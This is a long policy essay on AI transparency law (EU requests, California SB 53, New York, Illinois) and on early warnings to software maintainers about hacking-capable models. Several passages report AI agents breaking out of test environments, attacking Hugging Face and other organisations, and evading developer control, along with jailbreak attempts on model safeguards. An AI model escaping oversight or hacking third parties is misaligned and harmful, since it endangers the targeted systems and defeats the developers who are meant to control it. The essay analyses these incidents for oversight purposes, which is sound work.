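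According to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. Her figures roughly match the total of more than 30 in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but Mondaq's article gives more than 30 for copyright alone.

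The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The requests are a step before any formal investigation, so they don't show whether the Commission would be willing to take a popular model off the market.

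The Commission is also trying to depend less on what developers report. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said that evaluating these models now takes great expertise and enough time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Those teams could see test results as they came in, months before a Model Report was due.

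Access of this kind might not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is overstated for signatories' dealings with the AI Office, since Measure 7.2 requires them to explain how they decided to proceed, and another measure requires them to keep a record of key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it. It applies much better to everyone else's access, since a customer who reads only the public summary may learn that a developer found the risk acceptable without learning how much risk it was prepared to accept.

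## Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report for every new frontier model. Like the EU's Model Report, it is due by the day of release, but the developer posts it on its website and doesn't have to send it to an official. SB 53 gives nobody the power to delay a release because of what the report contains.

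State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier and much stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required safeguards and risk assessments, subject to outside audit, before release, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and convened a working group on frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July. SB 53 relied on disclosure and dropped the release ban.

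### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for later training reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies even though neither stage passes the threshold alone.

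Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), every such developer must publish seven facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all seven on half a page without having run a single safety test.

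Large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, have more obligations. A start-up whose revenue first passes that level in 2027 therefore becomes a large developer in January 2028, regardless of how capable the models it releases before then are. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

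In its transparency report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its frontier AI framework. The framework is a safety policy that the developer must write, publish and follow. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

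This gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run 200 biology tests before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both run 150 tests, the first has broken its own framework and risks a fine, while the second has probably complied. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. That detail also affects the transparency reports, because a report only has to summarise what the developer did under its framework.

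A developer can also change its framework shortly before a release, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. If it loosened a threshold on March 1 and released a model on March 2, readers might not see the new threshold until March 31.

### Which dangers count

The required summaries concern only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

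- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out much of what the software maintainer needs to know. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in her library and then directs the attack himself, a human is overseeing the conduct, so the developer may have no duty to summarise its tests of how well the model helps human hackers. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Developers often publish these test results in their system cards anyway, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require them to.

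The insurer gets even less, because a model that misreads medical bills could cost it a lot of money without coming anywhere near the threshold for a catastrophe.

### What the bill lost in the summer of 2025

The same committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the versions from that summer with the law Newsom signed on September 29.

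| | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the report | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Outside testers | Time and extent of their access before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | Extent to which they were involved |
| Decision to release | If release posed a catastrophic risk, the reasons for going ahead, how the developer decided, and the limits of its assessments | No equivalent |
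| Internal use | Public risk assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

At least one change strengthened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. There was also a case for simpler reports, since a developer that had to publish its reasons for accepting a catastrophic risk might have written them mainly to protect itself in court. But the details about outside testers would have taken almost no effort to provide, because a developer already knows how many days it gave a tester and what the contract forbids the tester to publish. Without those facts, readers can't tell a thorough evaluation from a brief one.

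The deadline was the same in July, so concurrent disclosure was not one of September's concessions.

### A lead time of zero

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". A developer can therefore publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, but not later. Delays like Google's and xAI's in 2025 would now be violations if the models passed the compute threshold.

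Publishing the report on the day a model is released does little harm to customers, who can wait before using the model. But it leaves software maintainers unprotected and gives regulators no time to check the developer's claims before release. The legislators chose one public document with one deadline, which suits customers, the readers in least danger.

How early the report appears also depends on what counts as deployment. The law defines it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and sets no minimum number of users. If a developer gives ten companies a model for their own work on April 1 and opens it to the public on April 29, the report is due on April 1, which gives the public 28 days of lead time but the ten companies none.

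The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Some exception like this is necessary because the report has to cover how outside evaluators were involved, and they need the model before the developer can finish writing. But the law doesn't limit the number of evaluators or how long they have access. A security company that uses a new model to find flaws in its own products might also send the developer comments on the model. If the developer calls this evaluation, it can hold the report back until the public release, which eliminates the 28 days. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to identify every use that might count as deployment.

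A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report. The developer decides which modifications are substantial, and its framework must explain how. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so their readers may not know what standard they use. The rule also might not cover a change to the filters around a model. Loosening a filter may raise the risk more than another month of training, but it arguably doesn't modify the model itself. The mortgage rule avoids such disputes by listing the three changes that restart its waiting period.

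### OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card against the statutory list

Developers can meet the requirement by including the information in a larger document, such as a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has material on all four subjects that a large developer must summarise: the company's risk tests, their results, the outside testers, and the safeguards it relied on to justify the release.

The card goes further in places than the law clearly requires. For example, it includes biology results from outside evaluators that were more worrying than OpenAI's own. SB 53 requires a summary of the "extent" to which outside evaluators were involved, and a developer could argue that naming the evaluators and the subjects they tested is enough.

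The law also leaves some of the most useful questions open. Mowshowitz asked what test result would have put Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 over the higher biological threshold, which its card hadn't made clear to him. A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but it need not give a number, so a company could comply without answering him. Anthropic also said it had tested the model for longer than earlier ones. That would not have satisfied the July 2025 version of SB 53, which required developers to disclose how long outsiders had access and how extensive that access was. The enacted wording may not require a number of days.

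SB 53 doesn't prescribe an order or a set of headings either, so anyone comparing two AI developers has to search two long documents with different structures. Franchise sellers, by contrast, all list lawsuits in Item 3 of their disclosure documents.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require it to send the full text to anyone, so California's officials initially see the same redacted version as the public. EPA staff, by contrast, can see the chemical formula that a manufacturer withholds from its competitors.

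Many developers may never need to redact, because the law requires only summaries and a developer can omit an awkward result from a summary without leaving a visible gap. The duty to explain redactions therefore covers sensitive material that a developer blacks out, but not material it never includes.

The ban on false statements limits such omissions. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both bans extend beyond the transparency report, so a developer could violate them in a blog post or an interview. They don't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which protects a developer that tested carefully but missed a danger.

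SB 53 relies partly on employees to discover false statements. It forbids developers to retaliate when staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents report a violation to the attorney general. This would probably protect an evaluator who reports that a published score is wrong, but it might not protect an engineer on another team who reports the same thing. The September 2025 changes removed protection for contractors.

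Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify whether a report that is six weeks late counts as one violation or as a separate violation for each day. The fines apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that published no report, or a false one, would violate SB 53 without risking a fine under it.

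### Confidential summaries of internal use

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because no third party has received it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing.

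Because summaries are due every three months, the state could learn about the risks of a model's internal use after the model has been released to the public. Suppose a developer sends its summary on December 31, 2026, begins using a new model for its own research on January 4, and releases it to the public on March 1. By the time the next summary is due at the end of March, the developer's staff will have used the model for twelve weeks and the public for four.

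Developers can write more candidly in these summaries than they would on their websites, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. This arrangement is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend for sensitive details, but they would also give the public a high-level account. The July 2025 version of the bill would have provided one, but the final law doesn't.

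The value of the summaries also depends on who reads them. When Mondaq's guide appeared, the office had not yet released its official reporting system, and companies had to use the contact details on its website. The office has since gained at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report. The law gives the office no power to stop a company from using a model, even if the model worries the office's staff.

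### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over incidents including the attack on Hugging Face, in which the company's agents broke out of a test in July. It was the first state lawsuit over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The caption of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both of which predate SB 53.

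The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

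OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. Anthropic and Meta have also reported unauthorised hacking by their systems, which supports OpenAI's point that the problem is common but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on these claims.

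Most of the 80 incidents may not have been reportable under SB 53. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or meets another part of the definition. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, a loss of control that damaged property also counted.

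The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents less closely discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

In August, OpenAI proposed that California's SB 53 explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In September, it published its own policy for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency when unsure how significant an incident was.

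The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to face the $1 million maximum that SB 53 sets for a single violation. The unfair competition law may still be more effective, because Bonta doesn't have to connect OpenAI's statements to a possible catastrophe with more than 50 victims. He is also asking for orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which may matter more to the company than the money.

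### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Ziosi.

When several states require public reports, the strictest deadline can benefit readers in every state, because anyone can read a report on a developer's website. If one state required publication ten days before release, a developer could publish the report ten days before releasing the model nationwide, or keep the model out of that state until the ten days had passed. If the state were a large enough market to make that delay unattractive, readers elsewhere, including the maintainer, would get a lead time that their own legislators had not required.

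Developers dislike facing different rules in different states. In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI warned of the cost of fragmented regulation, according to Diario TI. By 2026 it was supporting what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass compatible laws that later form the basis of a national standard. Wiener also told a conference in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress copied SB 53's deadline, concurrent disclosure would become the national rule, and if Congress also overrode state laws, no state could require more.

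### California's proposals of November 2026

At the same conference, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for just over a month. He said the audits he had given up might return under California's next governor. A proposal for audits came sooner, on November 18, when Newsom published recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts.

The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds several changes to disclosure:

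- The state would set standards for transparency as well as for safety and security.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
- Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

State transparency standards could fix the weakest part of SB 53, because developers could no longer decide how much detail to promise. The computing power figure would also be easier to compare between companies than a paragraph about their research. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents would help less, unless developers also had to monitor their models well enough to notice incidents.

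With testing before release, an outside auditor would know what the model could do while there was still time to act. The maintainer would benefit only if the law also required an early warning to people like her. The three main recommendations in the governor's announcement don't include a fixed period between the end of testing and release, so an auditor could finish on Monday evening and the developer could release the model on Tuesday.

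Auditors may also be reluctant to give bad news to a company that pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. To counter this, the recommendations would have the state license auditors, and they suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies. A shortage of auditors could be a harder problem. In July 2025 the Assembly committee put audits off until 2030 to give the industry time to grow. A law passed this winter could need those auditors about three years earlier, and if too few are qualified, developers could face a queue like the EPA's or get hurried approvals.

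Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on November 23 that his staff had drafted AI safety legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, leaving them 16 days to pass one. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction to Newsom's signature. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January if the work is unfinished. The praise for Newsom's framework quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) comes from the governor's office, so it gives little indication of how much opposition a bill would face.

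## Early warning to software defenders about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The state laws don't entitle software maintainers to any notice before a model's release, but two developers gave them some in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 63 days before it made a model of that class generally available. Twenty-seven days before the first customers got GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and with 2 days left it confirmed that the model did.

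Software defenders need early warning because their code may contain decades-old flaws that caused no harm while few people had the skill to find them. A model that can find these flaws easily removes that protection.

### Reporting a flaw and warning about a model

Security researchers already give software maintainers time to act through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software, and publishes the details only after a set period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. The deadline gives maintainers time to write a patch and puts pressure on those who would rather ignore the report.

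Users also need time to install a patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was repaired, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention in which researchers publish the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A maintainer who releases a patch on day 20 can expect the details to become public around day 65.

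A warning about a model's general ability is much harder to act on than a report of a specific flaw. A flaw report identifies a program and usually explains how to reproduce the fault, so maintainers can start on a patch the same day. After a capability warning, they know only that their code may contain flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. They have to find those flaws before they can patch them, perhaps with weaker tools than the attackers will have. The usual 45- or 90-day disclosure period begins only after that search.

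O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and then adapted the routine to AI models in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). In their scheme, a finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, including government agencies, other AI developers and security companies.

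Their worked example is close to what happened two years later. In it, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The coordinator alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws so the owners can patch them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, and its attacks have little effect.

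The scheme works only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues also noted that nobody had set deadlines for reporting such capabilities. There were still no deadlines when the two companies gave their warnings in 2026, so each chose its own date.

### Project Glasswing and the release of Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

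These partners could run the model on their own code and on open-source programs, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Many had been using it for several weeks before the announcement, so the public learned of the model only after its release to partners.

The public got a system card and an account of what the model had found. Anthropic said it had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described a few that maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but anyone can check the details against it once Anthropic releases them.

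Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its lessons within 90 days, by July 6. It gave no date for a wider release, only an "eventual goal" of letting its users deploy such models safely. Maintainers outside the project therefore knew that the danger was coming, but not whether they had months or years to prepare.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the robust safeguards that a general release would need. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards it now considered strong enough. The first defenders given access to Mythos Preview had 63 days before this release, but the new partners had barely started. Anyone who had relied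 on the June 2 statement would have expected a longer wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

When a request looks like hacking, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, apparently because somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. It still complied by withdrawing both models from all customers, and restored access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).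 The defenders therefore lost their best tool too, though they could still use Anthropic's older models.

### The warnings about Astra

OpenAI gave its warning faster. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and said government agencies would help test the model.

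Announcing a preliminary result within a day is unusual, and it gave outsiders nearly as much time as OpenAI had. But the warning included no release date or advice on which kinds of software to check first.

On August 10, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber rather than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of an older model that OpenAI rated "High", one level below Astra. It answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work in OpenAI's tests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent. Only the upper tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's defender programme, included GPT-5.6-Cyber. The lower tier got a version of Sol with fewer restrictions, which answered 2 per cent of those requests, although it may have been more useful for simpler checks.

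On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and said it would be available "soon". During testing, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. OpenAI was reporting them to V8's maintainers, who therefore had a flaw report as well as the warning about the model's capabilities. If they received the report on September 1, a 90-day deadline would have fallen on November 30, almost three months after the release.

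Two days later, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even within Daybreak, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the model's advanced hacking abilities at first. Most defenders therefore had no chance to search their code using Astra's advanced hacking abilities before its release.

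News of the designation also took time to spread. Thailand's national computer emergency team published *Preparing for Impact* (2026) on September 4, after the rollout had begun, advising organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. A maintainer who relies on such bodies for news would have had no warning before the rollout, unless she had seen the one issued in August.

She had 27 days if she dropped everything on August 7 to act on an uncertain warning, but only 2 if she had other urgent work and waited for OpenAI to be sure. A disclosure law should therefore require the warning when a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Some warnings would prove false, and too many false warnings would teach maintainers to ignore them, so the developer should also say how likely it thinks the capability is and when it hopes to release the model.

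### The gaps and the time that patching takes

In May, Anthropic said a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The table compares each gap with that average, with the two disclosure deadlines, and with the 35 days the maintainer needed in the earlier invented example. A plus sign means days to spare, and a minus sign days short.

| Time needed | Mythos announcement to Fable 5: 63 days | First Astra warning to rollout: 27 days | Astra designation to rollout: 2 days |
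|---|---|---|---|
| Average patch, 14 days | +49 | +13 | −12 |
| Maintainer in the example, 35 days | +28 | −8 | −33 |
| CERT/CC deadline, 45 days | +18 | −18 | −43 |
| Project Zero deadline, 90 days | −27 | −63 | −88 |

The first row is too optimistic because it leaves out the time users take to install a patch. If they need the full 45 days that the convention allows after a patch, writing and installing it takes 14 + 45 = 59 days. That leaves 4 of Anthropic's 63 days for finding the flaw and checking that it is real. The 45 days are a custom rather than a measurement. A browser that updates itself overnight needs far less time, while a hospital that has to test every update may need more.

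The two-week average probably also leaves out the slowest cases, since it can include only flaws that have already been patched. By May 22 Anthropic had reported about 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day periods had only just begun and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

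Little had improved by the end of the summer. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 findings, of which less than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 9 per cent of the reports in those two groups. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which is still under 2 per cent of the findings. Garrity couldn't explain the discrepancy between the ledger and the dashboard.

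Companies repairing their own code can work much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These weren't necessarily severe, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to staffing. A company can assign engineers to its own program, whereas an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer.

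Maintainers need even more time when flaws queue up. If the maintainer of the small library has ten serious flaws to fix and each takes two weeks of her time, she needs 140 days. In 63 days she can finish four patches, and in 27 days just one. She would also have to keep up with fixes to the code her library depends on. The research group Epoch AI recorded a spike in published severe vulnerabilities after Anthropic's April announcement, and Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

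But neither release gave every user the abilities in the warning. In more than 1,000 hours of testing Fable's filters, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that works on a very broad range of requests), although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on further filters and account monitoring to catch requests the model does not refuse. If the safeguards hold, maintainers can keep patching after release.

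The more dangerous date may then be the day another developer releases a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, a maintainer who began work on April 7 had at least until December, almost eight months. This is the better argument for how Anthropic handled Mythos, because the announcement started the work long before such a release could force it. It is a weaker defence of the August warning, which left less time before other companies were expected to catch up.

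### Whether a warning helps attackers

A public warning also reaches criminals and foreign spies. They learn that the capability exists and which company to steal it from. Those who have been saving secret software flaws may use them before someone else finds and patches them.

O'Brien and colleagues would limit this risk by passing the information privately to the people who need it. That could work for a few agencies and power companies, but it can't work for the maintainers of many thousands of programs. A secret shared with that many people would soon leak, and a volunteer who maintains a library alone would probably be left out anyway.

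Anthropic and OpenAI gave up the first of O'Brien's two conditions, secrecy about the capability, and relied on the second, control over the model. This seems the better choice when a warning stays general. Knowing that a model can find browser flaws gives a browser company good reason to look for them but doesn't help a criminal find one. An attacker could immediately use details of a particular unpatched flaw, so both companies were right to tell only the maintainers. The choice also depends on the developer preventing theft of the model. OpenAI was strengthening the protection of Astra's weights when it issued its warning. If a rival had already stolen them, the publicity would have helped only the defenders.

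### Who gets in first

Glasswing's original partners included some of the richest companies in the world. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. OpenAI also allowed both companies and Cisco, among other firms, to build its security models into their products and services. A bank outside Glasswing had to defend itself without a tool that JPMorganChase could use.

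Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Its two groups of partners had about 200 members in total. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, Anthropic had reached no more than about one in a thousand of those who would need access.

The choice of partners is easier to defend given how many people use their software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's projects fix a flaw, users who have never heard of Glasswing benefit from the patch. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers apply for access. It couldn't have given everyone access without also giving it to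 attackers.

These are good reasons to restrict access to the model, but not to withhold the expected release date or a general description of the danger, which everyone can safely have. A date would have helped excluded maintainers more than another list of discoveries. Restricted access also needs published criteria, so that a small hospital-software company knows how to qualify and a rival that is turned down can see why. On October 6, 26 weeks after the launch, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three tiers that security teams can apply to join. Until then it had largely chosen the partners itself, although the government also has a role in selecting trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

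### Warning as advertising

Saying that a model is too dangerous to release can also help sell it. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it wrote. A critical brief, flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), advised company boards not to pay more or reorganise until somebody had independently verified Anthropic's claims. It described a test in which other tools produced eight findings, two of which matched Anthropic's showcase, in two minutes for 75 cents. However, Anthropic also claimed that Mythos could build working attacks, which is usually harder than finding flaws.

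Outside evidence supports the claim that the ability was real. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and lost time against its rivals, which publicity doesn't easily explain.

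The claimed number and severity of the flaws are more doubtful. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as severe. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 90.6 per cent were real flaws, but rated only 62.4 per cent as severe. If that rate holds for the rest, just under 3,900 of the findings are severe. Maintainers were more sceptical still. Of the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent severe and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainer examined five reported vulnerabilities and confirmed one.

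Thousands of severe flaws would still justify a warning. But each exaggerated report takes hours that a maintainer could have spent on a real one, so a company that inflates its numbers reduces the lead time it is offering. A disclosure standard could require the developer to give separate totals for the flaws a model has reported, those people have confirmed and those maintainers have fixed, and to update the totals every month. Anthropic's ledger contains much of this information, but according to Garrity the company did not update it from May 22 until about the start of September, when maintainers were deciding what to do about Astra.

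## Executive Order 14409 and thirty days of government access

In a staged release, federal officials may now get a model before any software defender does. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, but by the end of June the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

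### Earlier federal arrangements

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, focused mainly on reporting. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a very large model, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, which California's SB 53 also uses. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

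Voluntary testing outlasted it. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a Commerce Department body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major models before and after public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never publicly released. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards so testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

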